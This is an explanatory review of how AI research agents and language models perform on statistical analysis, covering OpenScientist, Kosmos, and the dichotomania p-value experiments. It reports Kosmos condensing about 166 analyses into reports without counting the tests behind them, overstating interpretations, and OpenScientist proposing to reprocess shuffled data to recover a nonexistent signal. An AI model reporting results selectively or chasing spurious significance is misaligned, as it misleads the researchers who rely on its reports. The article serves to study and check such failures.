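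Cox regression assumes that hazard ratios stay constant over time. None of the 18 analyses tested this assumption, which failed for several variables, including starting vision. The original code doesn't address this either, so an agent could match the reference perfectly and still report a doubtful p-value. When Wu and colleagues later asked for such checks, the agent ran them in 17 of 18 runs. Lack of knowledge therefore doesn't explain the earlier omission, much as it didn't explain GPT-5.4's treatment of the outliers in the tumour task.

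Wu and colleagues also criticise the original code for ignoring clustering within patients. This objection seems weaker, because Fu and colleagues included only the first treated eye of each patient, so the analysis has no paired eyes to correct for. A patient can have several rows in the Cox model, but the rows cover different periods, so the model never counts the patient twice at the same moment.

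### Which stages to delegate

Wu and colleagues conclude that agents are reliable at proposing questions and drafting plans, but that an expert should check the regression formula, the rules for including patients and the concordance. Their evidence strongly supports the need for those checks. As in P-Bench, the problems came mostly from how the agent specified the analysis rather than from arithmetic.

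The case for trusting the first two stages is weaker. A third of the proposed questions were about the same variable, whether a patient had completed the initial course of injections. The more original questions, such as those about ethnic disparities, averaged only 2.0 for feasibility because the dataset lacked the necessary information.

All nine plans chose the right main methods, but the instructions described every outcome as a length of time, which made those methods the obvious choice. The model could also retrieve the original study's published results when asked, including the 5,978 patients and the hazard ratio of 1.43. It evidently didn't copy them, since its own runs often produced different numbers, but they may have influenced its choice of methods. None of the three plans from Code specified the unit for vision or how to handle injections, so an expert needs to read the plan.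 The expert also needs to read the code, because the two best plans led to some of the worst analyses, while the least detailed plan led to one of the best.

Wu and colleagues also suggest that Kaplan–Meier estimation may be reliable, because the medians were almost identical across runs. Two of the three medians agree with the published ones. The third, how long vision stays at 70 letters or better, was 0.54 years in the agent's runs and 1.1 years in the paper by Fu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues don't discuss the gap. The agent may have used a different definition of when good vision ends, or the public code may differ from the published analysis. Either way, as in P-Bench, agreement between runs doesn't show that a result is right.

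This pilot study tested one model on one dataset that people had already cleaned, with three runs for each combination of product and instructions. Three of its five authors had also worked on the original study, so they knew the data well but were grading the agent against their own choices.

### OpenScientist and its ten attempts

OpenScientist is an open-source alternative to commercial research agents such as Edison Scientific's Kosmos. The user gives it a question and usually some data, and it works through rounds of hypotheses, analyses and literature searches before writing a report. In *OpenScientist*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) had specialists evaluate the agent in four clinical case studies, all of which used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

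One was a prespecified analysis of SEABIRD, a study of blood tests for Alzheimer's disease. The agent received the study's grant proposal and data on 325 people who had undergone blood tests and a brain scan for amyloid, a protein that builds up in the disease. It found that %ptau217, a measure of the protein tau, was the best single blood marker for predicting the scan result. People using different software had reached the same conclusion in a separate analysis. The specialists also checked every script and found that the reported results matched the output.

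The agent needed a lot of help from Roberts and colleagues, who ran the analysis ten times, correcting their instructions and data along the way, and presented the final version. In earlier runs, the agent read blank cells as zeros, so people with no scan result counted as free of amyloid. It treated duplicate records as separate people and used an amyloid cut-off from the literature instead of the study's own. It also sometimes left out sample sizes and confidence intervals.

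Checking that a report matches its code would catch none of these data errors. The specialists also had their own analysis to compare with, which a researcher with new data would not have.

In the second case study, the agent predicted survival from blood proteins in 500 people. Its model had a concordance of 0.796, compared with 0.615 for a model that used only age and sex. A reviewer judged this comparable to the best entries in a competition on the same data, although the agent's score came from its own split of the data rather than the competition's test set. The specialists considered the statistics largely correct but found some biological explanations overconfident.

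The third case study compared gene activity in brain cells with and without tangles of tau. An expert recalculated the differences and got nearly the same values as the agent (a correlation of 0.983). But the cells came from only eight donors, and the agent's test treated the cells as independent, as the ordinary test did with patients in the clinic example. The agent mentioned the problem and checked whether the differences were consistent across donors, but it didn't switch to a method that accounts for it. The expert's recalculation therefore supports the sizes of the differences but not the p-values. The agent included one gene in its proposed mechanism because the difference was statistically significant, although the gene's activity was only about 1% lower in cells with tangles.

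The fourth test was the toughest. The agent developed hypotheses about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and tested them on 162 new samples and on a copy of those samples with the disease stages shuffled. Any pattern in the shuffled copy is due to chance. The agent found 6,653 differences in gene activity in the real data and 582 in the shuffled data. After a correction for multiple testing, shuffled labels should usually produce almost none. Roberts and colleagues describe only one shuffle, and because many genes rise and fall together, one unlucky shuffle could explain the 582.

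The agent noticed that the signal in the shuffled data was weak and suspected a processing problem, but it suggested reprocessing the data to recover a signal that didn't exist. Roberts and colleagues report in their results that three of the four hypotheses had no support in the shuffled data, yet acknowledge in their discussion that some hypotheses kept statistical support after shuffling. They also note that OpenScientist doesn't correct for multiple testing across its rounds of analysis.

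These case studies can't provide an error rate. Roberts and colleagues ran OpenScientist with data on 29 topics and wrote up seven, four of them as main case studies. They chose which to write up largely by whether users had stayed involved and experts had finished their evaluations. If users lost interest when the results were poor, the worst failures would be missing. The team also included researchers who had already published on SEABIRD, so some of the judging may not have been independent.

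## How language models interpret a p-value

The agent in the Moorfields study usually reported its numbers correctly but sometimes misinterpreted them. McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) tested interpretation on its own in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*. They gave language models short summaries of invented studies, including a p-value, and asked what the studies showed. "Dichotomania" is the habit of sorting results into "significant" and "non-significant" and treating the two groups as different in kind.

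### Three questions about two studies

In the first study, patients with terminal cancer wrote every day about either their own blessings (Group A) or other people's misfortunes (Group B). Group A lived for an average of 8.2 months after diagnosis and Group B for 7.5 months. The model had to choose the most accurate summary: Group A lived longer on average, Group A lived less long, there was no difference, or it is impossible to tell. In one version of the question, every option began with a phrase limiting it to the study's participants, and a second version left the phrase out.

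The right answer is that Group A lived longer, an average of 8.2 months compared with 7.5. The researchers in the story followed the patients until all of them had died, so that 0.7-month difference is a fact about those patients whatever the p-value. The p-value is relevant to whether writing about blessings would help other patients. If it were 0.27, the evidence for that would be weak.

In the second study, 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B. In one question, the model had to predict whether a new patient from the same population would be more likely, less likely or equally likely to recover if given Drug A instead of Drug B, or answer that this was impossible to determine. In another, its only options were to advise doctors to prescribe Drug A, to advise them to prescribe Drug B, or to tell them there was no difference.

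McShane and colleagues used ten p-values for each question, ranging from 0.01 to 0.27 for the cancer study and from 0.01 to 0.26 for the drug comparison. Two of them, 0.049 and 0.051, fall just on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. If the two drug groups are equal in size, a p-value of 0.049 corresponds to about 302 patients in each group, and 0.051 to about 297. The 95% confidence interval for Drug A's advantage runs from 0.04 to 15.96 percentage points in the first case and from −0.03 to 16.03 in the second. A difference of about five patients per group does not justify a different conclusion about the drug.

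### What happened at 0.05

The researchers tested twelve models in August and September 2024, asking each question 100 times at each p-value. Five were from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo up to GPT-4o), three were versions of Google's Gemini 1.0 and 1.5, and four were versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5. They later added o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025 that works through a problem before answering.

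The table shows the number of right answers out of 100, first at p = 0.049 and then at p = 0.051. The figures come from the detailed results in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*. The cancer column uses the version without the limiting phrase.

| Model | Cancer patients | Predicting recovery | Choosing a drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 → 94 | 100 → 31 | 100 → 99 |
| GPT-4 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 1 | 100 → 100 |
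| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 → 100 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 99 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Average of the twelve 2024 models | 100 → 83 | 98 → 29 | 96 → 58 |
| o3-mini | 100 → 94 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 18 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result on the cancer question is the most striking. When the options lacked the limiting phrase, it went from always right at one p-value to always wrong at the other. With the phrase, it got all 100 right at both p-values, so it could evidently tell that 8.2 is more than 7.5. Without it, the model seems to have treated a question about these patients as a question about patients in general.

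Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude model in the test, scored 100, but this may be weak evidence that it can interpret p-values. The right answer was Option A in all three questions at every p-value, so a model that ignored the p-value or always chose the first option would have got the same score.

Answers also changed at p-values above 0.05. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still recommended Drug A 99 times out of 100 at p = 0.051, but never at 0.099. GPT-4o recommended it 92 times at 0.099 and 36 times at 0.101, which suggests that it was also using 0.10, another conventional threshold.

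### Two errors with the same cause

Language models sometimes treat "not significant" as "no difference". On the cancer question without the limiting phrase, Claude 3 Sonnet answered that the groups were no different in 1,566 of its 3,000 attempts, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 770 and GPT-4 Turbo in 588. This was false, because the averages given in the summary differed. When asked to choose a drug, Gemini 1.5 Flash recommended Drug A every time at p = 0.049 and answered that there was no difference every time at p = 0.051.

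The other error is to treat the significance threshold as a point where evidence appears or disappears. This error accounts for most of the wrong predictions about recovery. When the p-value was above the threshold, the models rarely answered that the drugs were equally good. They usually answered that it was impossible to determine which was better, although at p = 0.049 they had answered definitively that it was Drug A.

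*Abandon Statistical Significance* (2017) describes the same habit in researchers, who take a result that reaches the threshold as proof of a difference and one that misses it as proof of no difference, and so can see a conflict between two studies that agree. In Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025), McShane gives an example of two entirely compatible results, an initial study with p = 0.005 and a repeat with p = 0.19. The z-scores are 2.81 and 1.31. If the studies are the same size and the effects point the same way, the difference of 1.50 has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so it is only 1.06 standard deviations from zero (p = 0.29). A language model summarising the two papers might still report that the second failed to confirm the first.

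### Whether the answers were really wrong

The cancer question has one correct answer, at least when the options mention only the people in the study. The answers about the drugs are more debatable. "Impossible to determine" is a reasonable answer for a single study with p = 0.051, because Drug A's lead could be due to chance.

But it is just as reasonable at 0.049. McShane and colleagues point out that if every size of difference between the drugs was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that Drug A is better is one minus half the p-value. That is 97.55% at p = 0.049, 97.45% at p = 0.051, and still 87% at p = 0.26. A doctor choosing between two drugs with the same price and side effects should therefore prescribe Drug A in every version of the question. Other assumptions would give different probabilities, but no sensible ones would produce a large drop between 0.049 and 0.051.

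Nobody had given the models a threshold or asked them whether to reject a null hypothesis, and the prediction question asked only which statement was most accurate. The stronger defence, that some decisions need a threshold, therefore doesn't apply to them. It applies to a physics collaboration that promises to announce a discovery only at five sigma, which has to treat 4.99 and 5.01 differently.

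### The same habit in people

McShane and Gal had already asked researchers in fields such as medicine, psychology and economics, as well as statisticians, these questions. The researchers were much more likely to answer correctly when the p-value was below 0.05, even on the cancer question. Statisticians made the same mistakes somewhat less often. In *Blinding Us to the Obvious?*, McShane and Gal (2016) suggested that the emphasis on null hypothesis tests in academic training and reporting may lead researchers to think this way.

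People and models both did better when asked which drug to prescribe than when asked which would work better. At p = 0.051, the twelve models averaged 58% on prescribing and 29% on predicting. The limiting phrase in the cancer question helped several of the models but made little difference to people.

The human studies didn't use p-values of 0.049 and 0.051, which limits the comparison. Their closest p-values on either side of the threshold were 0.025 and 0.075, with z-scores of 2.24 and 1.78. The evidence is meaningfully weaker at 0.075, so a researcher could reasonably be a bit less confident about the drugs. The studies show that people and models make the same kind of error, but they can't show whose is worse.

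McShane and colleagues think the models learned the habit from human writing. The habit is common in psychology articles. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles from ten psychology journals, all of which discussed a non-significant result. They estimate that between 76% and 85% of such articles treated the result as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% explicitly raised the possibility that the effect existed but the study had missed it. They applied a strict standard, counting phrases such as "the groups were similar" as claims of no effect, and where an article had several statements they usually picked the most revealing one.

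The models' explanations fit this account. GPT-4o justified its answers by comparing the p-value with 0.05, as human respondents had tended to do. When McShane and colleagues left out the p-value in a handful of extra trials, the models' answers still mentioned statistical significance. In one trial, GPT-4o's answer included the objection that the summary didn't mention whether the difference was significant.

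This is suggestive, but nobody has tested the cause directly, for example by training similar models on text with and without the error. Human writing also contains many warnings against the error, and learning from human writing doesn't explain why the models differed so much. In Kellogg Insight's article, McShane speculates that newer and larger models may do worse because they mimic people better, but the results don't show a clear trend of that kind. On predicting recovery at p = 0.051, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right four times, GPT-4 once, GPT-4o 31 times, and o3-mini never.

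### Better instructions and newer models

McShane and colleagues tried to correct the models by adding the six principles from the American Statistical Association's 2016 guidance to the question. They also tried adding only the principle that warns against basing a conclusion solely on whether a p-value passes a threshold. They expected this to help, but on predicting recovery at p = 0.051, the average for the twelve models fell from 29% to 5% with all six principles and to 13% with the single one.

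Some of this may be caution rather than threshold thinking. With the single principle added, Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped predicting that Drug A would be better at any of the five p-values in the published tables, including 0.01, which is too cautious but at least consistent. Claude 3 Haiku's result was worse. It had been right at every p-value, but after reading the six principles it was right 100 times at 0.049 and never at 0.051, so the warning seems to have caused the mistake. The single principle helped o3-mini a little, raising its score on the same question from 0 to 37.

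All 13 models are now old, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with models from 2026. In a different test, reported in *Can Large Language Models Replace Statistical Software?*, Staudt (2026) asked seven models to check for a link between kick-scooters and knee pain in a survey of 134 Swiss schoolchildren. Knee pain was more common among the riders (59 of 114) than among the others (6 of 20), but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.12 with a standard correction for small tables, 0.07 without it). With only 20 children who didn't ride, the survey can't rule out a large difference. Staudt gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 the top grade for interpreting the result, and GPT-5.4 Thinking the second-highest. These grades are encouraging, but they come from one task and one grader, and Staudt didn't vary the p-value to see whether the models' interpretations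 would change.

*Classifying 25 Misinterpretations of Statistical Tests* reports a test in which six model configurations judged 25 false statements about significance tests. The models rejected most of the statements, and did better when they judged them one at a time. But their explanations often introduced new errors, including a ritual reliance on thresholds. A model can therefore correctly label a statement as false and then make a similar mistake in its explanation, which a multiple-choice test wouldn't reveal.

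Users can also introduce the error through their instructions. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5.2-Codex answer research questions on a scale from 0 (a strong "No") to 100 (a strong "Yes"). On this scale, the natural score for an inconclusive result is about 50. But their prompt told the agent to answer "No" when there was no evidence of a relationship and to take statistical significance into account. An agent that follows this instruction will report a small, inconclusive study as a negative one. The agent also sometimes made the opposite mistake, giving a strong "Yes" after the researchers had shuffled the data to destroy every real relationship, in some cases because it had misunderstood statistical significance.

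People often suggest asking for effect sizes and confidence intervals as well as p-values. No published study seems to have tested whether this corrects the habit in language models, and the evidence on people is mixed. *Not a panacea* describes an experiment in which medical students read research abstracts with different amounts of statistical detail. Descriptive statistics and effect sizes reduced their misconceptions about p-values in one of three medical contexts, with no systematic difference in the other two. Readers can also treat a confidence interval as a threshold if they only check whether it includes zero.

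### Why re-running the code doesn't help

Suppose an agent analyses the drug study, gets p = 0.051 and writes that the two drugs are equally effective. Someone who re-runs its code will get 52%, 44% and 0.051 again. The data, the test and the arithmetic are correct, and the numbers in the report match the output. Re-running the code won't reveal the mistake, which is the agent's claim that the drugs are equally effective.

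*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that agents are better at programming than at science because running a program can show that it is wrong, and the agent can then fix it. Running an analysis doesn't test the claim about the world in the same way. An agent that writes "equally effective" gets no error message, however many times it repeats the calculation. Scientists who checked Kosmos's reports also found that interpretation was a weak point.

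A person has to compare the sentence with the estimate and its confidence interval to find the error. An accurate version would be that more patients recovered on Drug A, and that the study is compatible with anything from almost no advantage to a large one. A checker can also give the model the same summary with the p-value changed from 0.051 to 0.049 and see whether the conclusion changes. Both checks are quick, but the first works only if the checker doesn't tend to make the same error.

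## Kosmos: biological and medical findings re-analysed by scientists

Re-running an agent's code reproduces its mistakes, so a stronger check is for a scientist to re-analyse the same data from scratch. Two groups did this for Kosmos, a research agent that Edison Scientific launched in November 2025. The company had experts check 102 statements from Kosmos's reports. Two outside researchers then tested three of its claims about radiation biology against randomly chosen genes.

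### From 166 analyses to a few reports

A user gives Kosmos a dataset and an open-ended objective, such as explaining why cooling protects mouse brains from injury. Kosmos then works in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it gives up to ten tasks to smaller agents, which analyse the data or search the literature. It adds their results to a shared record, which it uses to choose the next tasks. An investigation averages 166 data analyses, 42,000 lines of code, 36 literature searches and 1,500 papers, according to *Kosmos*, the company's technical report (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025).

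Kosmos condenses all this into three or four reports. Every statement in them links to a paper or to the code behind it, so a reader can trace any number to its source. But the reader can't easily see how much Kosmos left out. Each reported discovery contains about 25 claims and draws on eight or nine of the smaller agents' runs, so four discoveries use at most 36 runs out of about 200. Many of the other runs were presumably dead ends or preparation, but some must have included significance tests. Without a count of those tests, nobody can correct the reported p-values for multiple testing.

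Rodriques and Hinks (2025) acknowledge in *Kosmos*, the developers' launch announcement, that the agent often "chases statistically significant yet scientifically irrelevant findings". In their experience, the longer it runs, the more likely it is to pursue spurious correlations. They also often run it several times on the same objective to see which lines of research it pursues. This is a good way to get ideas, but it increases the number of tests.

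### Checking 102 statements

Mitchener and colleagues took the 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. The experts received the report and the dataset, but not the code or papers that Kosmos cited. For each statement about the data, the experts wrote their own analysis and judged whether it supported or refuted the statement.

The technical report gives only percentages for each type of statement, but just one set of whole numbers fits them:

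| Type of statement | Checked | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

At the overall rate, a discovery with 25 claims would contain about five false ones. Rodriques and Hinks describe the 79.4% as the share of Kosmos's "conclusions" that are accurate. This is generous, since more than half of the statements were results of data analysis, and the interpretations, which are closest to what most people would call conclusions, were accurate much less often. The figure for interpretations, 11 out of 19, is also very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 77%, and should be wider because statements from the same report are likely to be right or wrong together.

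For data analysis, the experts only had to confirm the central idea of a claim, so a p-value could be well off and still pass. For interpretations, they were told to assume that the results in the report were correct, so the share of interpretations that were both reasonable and based on correct results may be below 57.9%.

Experts could also answer "unsure" at first, for example if their own result was unclear or insignificant. If the statement was the problem, the company clarified it and asked for a definite answer. Mitchener and colleagues don't report how many answers changed this way.

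One refuted statement was about mice whose brains had been kept warm. Kosmos reported a very strong and significant negative correlation between carnosine, a small molecule found in the brain, and the proportion of polyunsaturated fats in a class of membrane lipids. The expert found a weak correlation with a p-value of about 0.3, and concluded that the agent had mixed up the values for some of the mice. The group had only five or six mice, so a couple of misplaced values could easily create a strong correlation.

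A statement can also pass the check without being very informative. Kosmos reported that the correlation between carnosine and betaine "lost significance" after adjustment for a third molecule, falling from 0.910 to 0.744 (p = 0.149). The expert reproduced these numbers exactly. But the p-value corresponds to a sample of six mice. At that sample size, the 95% confidence interval around 0.744 runs from about −0.40 to 0.98, so the data can't show whether the adjustment removed the correlation or barely changed it.

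Mitchener and colleagues think the low score for Kosmos's interpretations is probably due to its tendency to confuse statistical significance with scientific value. In one case, Kosmos found that polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of the lipids in cooled mice and 30.0% in warm ones, a statistically significant difference, and suggested that this shift helps the brain adapt to cold. The expert objected that the shift might be far too small to do so. The untreated mice were also in between, at 30.6%, and not significantly different from either group.

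### Faults in the published discoveries

The technical report presents seven discoveries, and its account of them includes several statistical faults. Two are in a study of how neurons connect, based on eight brain reconstructions from five species. Kosmos rescaled the measurements, and the curves for the species almost overlapped. It then ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on every pair of curves and concluded that the distributions differed.

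The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves. With 100 neurons in each sample, the gap must reach about 19 percentage points to be significant at 0.05. With 10,000 in each, 1.9 points is enough, a gap too small to notice on a graph. Mitchener and colleagues call Kosmos's conclusion erroneous. The test result may have been correct, because the null hypothesis is that the distributions are identical, and distributions from different species rarely are. The mistake was using the test to judge whether the distributions have roughly the same shape. The size of the gap would have shown that better than a p-value.

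The other fault came from fitting lognormal distributions, in which the logarithms of the values follow a normal curve. If the mean of the logarithms is μ, the median of the original values is e^μ, so a negative μ implies that the typical neuron has less than one synapse. Kosmos's software produced a negative μ for two of the eight datasets on synapse counts, and for two on the number of partner neurons.

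The researchers left out these impossible fits when they compared Kosmos's estimates with the published ones. They reported high concordance, with correlations of 0.77 for synapses and 0.46 for partners. Although leaving out the worst fits was bound to improve the agreement, at most six datasets remained for each comparison, and with that few, correlations of that size have p-values of about 0.07 and 0.36. Most of the remaining estimates were within one standard deviation of the published values, which is better evidence of agreement.

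In a study of solar cells, people warned Kosmos before the run that it had previously miscalculated the fill factor, a measure of a cell's quality. Their instructions were to use the values in a summary table if its own were different. The published run therefore benefited from earlier failures, as did OpenScientist's analysis of SEABIRD.

The company checked some discoveries with its own data-analysis agent. Kosmos had claimed that certain proteins around neurons start to decline faster at a particular point in Alzheimer's disease (p = 0.017). Mitchener and colleagues gave the agent this claim and the same data five times, and all five analyses supported it. Repeating the analysis protects somewhat against random slips, but not against a mistake that the agent makes consistently, as GPT-5.4 often did on P-Bench.

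They also looked for the decline in another group's gene activity data and reported a p-value of 2.75 × 10⁻⁹². The Mann–Whitney test they used can't produce a value that small without hundreds of observations on each side, so they must have counted each cell as an observation. Cells from the same brain resemble each other, so treating them as independent greatly exaggerates the evidence for the decline, though the decline may well be real.

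### SOD2: similar effects, very different p-values

Kosmos did much better in a study of fibrosis, the scarring of heart muscle. The study used Mendelian randomization, which treats inherited genetic variants as a natural experiment. Some people inherit variants that raise their levels of a protein called SOD2. If they also have less fibrosis, and the variants affect the heart only through SOD2, then the protein probably reduces fibrosis.

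Human analysts ran the same kind of analysis separately. The z-scores and standard errors in this table follow from the published effects and p-values:

| | Kosmos | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of SOD2 | −0.231 | −0.258 |
| p-value | 4.23 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.22 × 10⁻²² |
| z-score | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Standard error | 0.032 | 0.026 |

One p-value is about 3.5 billion times the other, although the human estimate of the effect is only 12% larger than Kosmos's and its standard error only 17% smaller. Small differences like these change the p-value enormously this far out in the tail of the normal curve. Kosmos's answer would fail P-Bench's Strict rule, but both p-values lead to the same conclusion. Mitchener and colleagues don't explain the gap, which could come from a slightly different choice of genetic variants or another formula for the standard error.

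The two analyses agreed on nearly all the significant proteins, which is more reassuring than agreement on one. Both used a Bonferroni threshold of 3.52 × 10⁻⁵ (0.05 divided by about 1,420 tests), and each found 32 significant proteins, 31 of them the same. The two sets of effect estimates for those 31 proteins had a correlation of 0.9991.

Kosmos also had trouble with colocalization, which tests whether the same genetic variant is responsible for both the protein level and the fibrosis. Without this check, two neighbouring variants could give a false impression of cause and effect. Many p-values in the data were zero, as happens when a number is too small for the computer's usual format. Kosmos needed to find the variant with the strongest association in each region, but it wrongly picked thousands. Clashing column names then caused more errors when it merged the tables, and some of the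 required information was missing.

Kosmos moved on to fine-mapping, a related method, without repairing the colocalization analysis. Fine-mapping pointed to a shared variant, and both Kosmos and the human analysts eventually put the probability that the variant was shared above 99.9%. Unlike the mix-up of the mice, this failure was easy to notice, because the colocalization could not run properly.

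The SOD2 result is good evidence that Kosmos can carry out a complicated analysis when someone specifies the method. The user's instructions named Mendelian randomization, colocalization and fine-mapping, along with software for each, so Kosmos had little chance to choose a bad test. The agreement between the two analyses can't show that SOD2 reduces fibrosis, because both depend on the same data and the same assumption about how the variants act. Experiments to test this were under way when Mitchener and colleagues wrote. Kosmos's explanation of the effect was less well supported than its calculations. It proposed that a variant disrupts the site where a small RNA molecule, miR-222, attaches to the gene's transcript, but current databases predict no such site there.

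### ATF3: one significant result from several databases

In another study, Kosmos looked for genetic variants that protect against type 2 diabetes. It ranked them by a score it had invented, which included a point for laboratory evidence that a regulatory protein binds to the DNA at that location. Kosmos then found 3.3 times as much of this evidence in the top fifth of the ranking as in the bottom fifth (p < 0.001), which Mitchener and colleagues take as confirmation that the ranking works. But the comparison is circular, however small the p-value, because the same evidence raises a variant's score.

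The highest-ranked variant lies near five genes, and Kosmos had a list of 12 regulatory proteins whose binding the variant might disrupt. To find out whether any of the 12 controls those genes, Kosmos searched several databases, five of which are named in the technical report. It kept only the results for the 12 proteins. One result was significant, with two of the five genes listed as targets of the protein ATF3 (p = 0.042). A second match for ATF3 had a p-value of 0.31. Kosmos made ATF3 part of its explanation of how the variant protects against diabetes.

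Mitchener and colleagues mention no correction for the number of proteins or databases. The software reports both a raw p-value and one adjusted for the tests within a single database, and they don't say which of these the 0.042 is. If it is the raw value, the result is very weak. Even for only the two matches that the report describes, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.025, and 0.042 misses it. With 12 independent tests, one for each protein, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.042 or lower would be 1 − 0.958¹², or about 40%, even if none of the proteins were related to the genes. An adjusted value would be more convincing, but it still wouldn't account for the search across databases.

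The researchers found support for part of the explanation in other data, which link the variant to SSR1, one of the five genes, and SSR1 to diabetes. These data do not show that ATF3 is involved.

### An audit with random genes

Twelve days after Kosmos launched, Humza Nusrat of Henry Ford Health in Detroit and Omar Nusrat of Toronto Metropolitan University published *When AI Does Science* (2025), an independent audit of the system. They used Kosmos to generate new hypotheses about how cells and tumours respond to radiation, rather than re-examining the company's seven discoveries. They rebuilt its analyses from public data and compared each claim with an empirical null distribution.

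An ordinary p-value relies on a formula for what chance would produce, whereas an empirical null distribution comes from repeating the analysis many times on inputs that should have no special connection to the outcome. To test a Kosmos claim that five particular genes predict an outcome, the auditor draws five genes at random, calculates the same statistic, and repeats this 10,000 times. The empirical p-value is the share of random draws that do at least as well as Kosmos's genes. The method can show that a claim is true but unremarkable, because almost any genes would have predicted the outcome about as well.

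The table compares the two kinds of p-value. The ordinary p-values for OGT and CDO1 can be calculated from the correlations and the number of cell lines.

| Kosmos's claim | Data | Result | Ordinary p | Empirical p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA damage genes predict the p53 response | 4 cell lines | ρ = −0.40 | 0.60 | 0.756 |
| OGT predicts how strongly one group of genes is repressed | 16 cell lines | r = 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.341 |
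| CDO1 predicts how strongly another group is activated | 16 cell lines | r = 0.70 | 0.003 | 0.0039 |
| A 12-gene signature predicts cancer recurrence: concordance | 248 patients | 0.613 | not given | 0.0166 |
| The same signature: hazard ratio | 248 patients | 2.46 | 0.007 | 0.374 |

#### Four cell lines

Kosmos's first claim was that cells with more active DNA damage genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that helps damaged cells stop dividing. For each cell line, Nusrat and Nusrat averaged the activity of Kosmos's five genes before radiation and the increase in activity of nine p53 target genes six hours after it. The Spearman correlation between the two averages was −0.40, so the relationship was slightly negative, the opposite of what Kosmos claimed. Of the 10,000 random sets of five genes, 75.6% gave a correlation at least as far from zero. Nusrat and Nusrat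 count the claim as refuted.

But with only four cell lines, the correlation could hardly have been significant. Four items can be ranked in 24 orders (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). If the order is random, all 24 are equally likely, and only two give a perfect correlation, one in each direction. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/24, or 0.083, so even if Kosmos's genes had predicted the order of the p53 response perfectly, the result would not have been significant at 0.05 in a two-sided test. A one-sided test could reach significance, at 1/24 or 0.042, but only with a perfect result.

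The same counting explains the audit's p-value. Of the 24 orders, 18 give a correlation of at least 0.40 in either direction. That is a p-value of 18/24, or 0.75, almost exactly the value obtained from the 10,000 random gene sets. The ordinary p-value of 0.60 comes from an approximation that is unreliable with so few cell lines.

The data were almost useless for testing the claim, so they didn't refute it. Reading p = 0.756 as proof that the claim is false repeats the mistake that language models make when they treat "not significant" as "no effect". Kosmos deserves criticism instead for presenting a pattern in four cell lines as a discovery.

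#### OGT and CDO1

The second hypothesis was that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, before radiation predicts how strongly breast cancer cells respond to it. Nusrat and Nusrat took the 250 genes whose response varied most between cell lines and sorted them into three clusters. They used the most repressed cluster to test OGT and the most activated one to test CDO1.

OGT did no better than a typical gene, since 34.1% of random genes had a correlation at least as strong. Only 0.39% of random genes matched CDO1's correlation of 0.70, and Nusrat and Nusrat call CDO1 a well-supported discovery.

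How impressive this result is depends on how Kosmos found CDO1. The empirical p-value compares CDO1 with a gene picked at random, but Kosmos had access to the same data and may have picked CDO1 because it correlated well. If 0.39% of genes do as well, a search through 20,000 genes would find about 78. After a Bonferroni correction, a p-value of 0.0039 stays below 0.05 only if Kosmos considered 12 or fewer genes. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that Kosmos may have used the scientific literature to find CDO1, which would make a wide search less likely, but they don't report how many candidates it tried.

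Cancer subtype could also explain the correlation more simply. The activated cluster was associated with basal-like breast cancer, an aggressive subtype, so any gene that is more active in basal-like cells would tend to correlate with the cluster, whether or not the gene affects the response to radiation. Comparing cell lines within the same subtype would help separate these possibilities, although there are only 16 lines to divide. A new set of cell lines would be the best test, and Nusrat and Nusrat agree that independent data or experiments are ideal.

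#### Two p-values for one hazard ratio

The third hypothesis was that the average activity of 12 genes in a prostate tumour predicts whether the cancer will recur after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. The hazard ratio was 2.46, so a patient whose score was one unit higher than another's had about two and a half times the rate of recurrence. The ordinary test gave p = 0.007. When Nusrat and Nusrat compared the hazard ratio with those of 5,000 randomly chosen sets of 12 genes, the p-value was 0.374.

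These p-values come from tests of different null hypotheses. In the ordinary test, the null hypothesis is that the signature has no relationship with recurrence, and 0.007 is fairly strong evidence against that. In the empirical test, it is that Kosmos's signature is no better than 12 genes picked at random. Both p-values could be right, because random genes sometimes predict how a cancer will develop. Venet, Dumont and Detours showed in 2011 that most random gene signatures are significantly associated with outcomes in breast cancer. Many genes become more active when tumour cells are dividing quickly, so an average of almost any genes may partly measure how fast the tumour is growing. Nusrat and Nusrat favour this explanation.

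It doesn't fit all of their results, though. If random signatures predicted recurrence as well as Kosmos's, they would have similar concordance. But most were close to 0.5, which is no better than guessing, and only 1.66% reached Kosmos's 0.613.

A more likely reason is that the hazard ratio depends on the units of the score. It measures the change in risk per unit of average gene activity, and one unit can be a small difference between patients for one signature and a large one for another. Variations in the activity of unrelated genes tend to cancel out in an average, so a random signature may vary little between patients. Its hazard ratio per unit is then very imprecise and can be large by chance.

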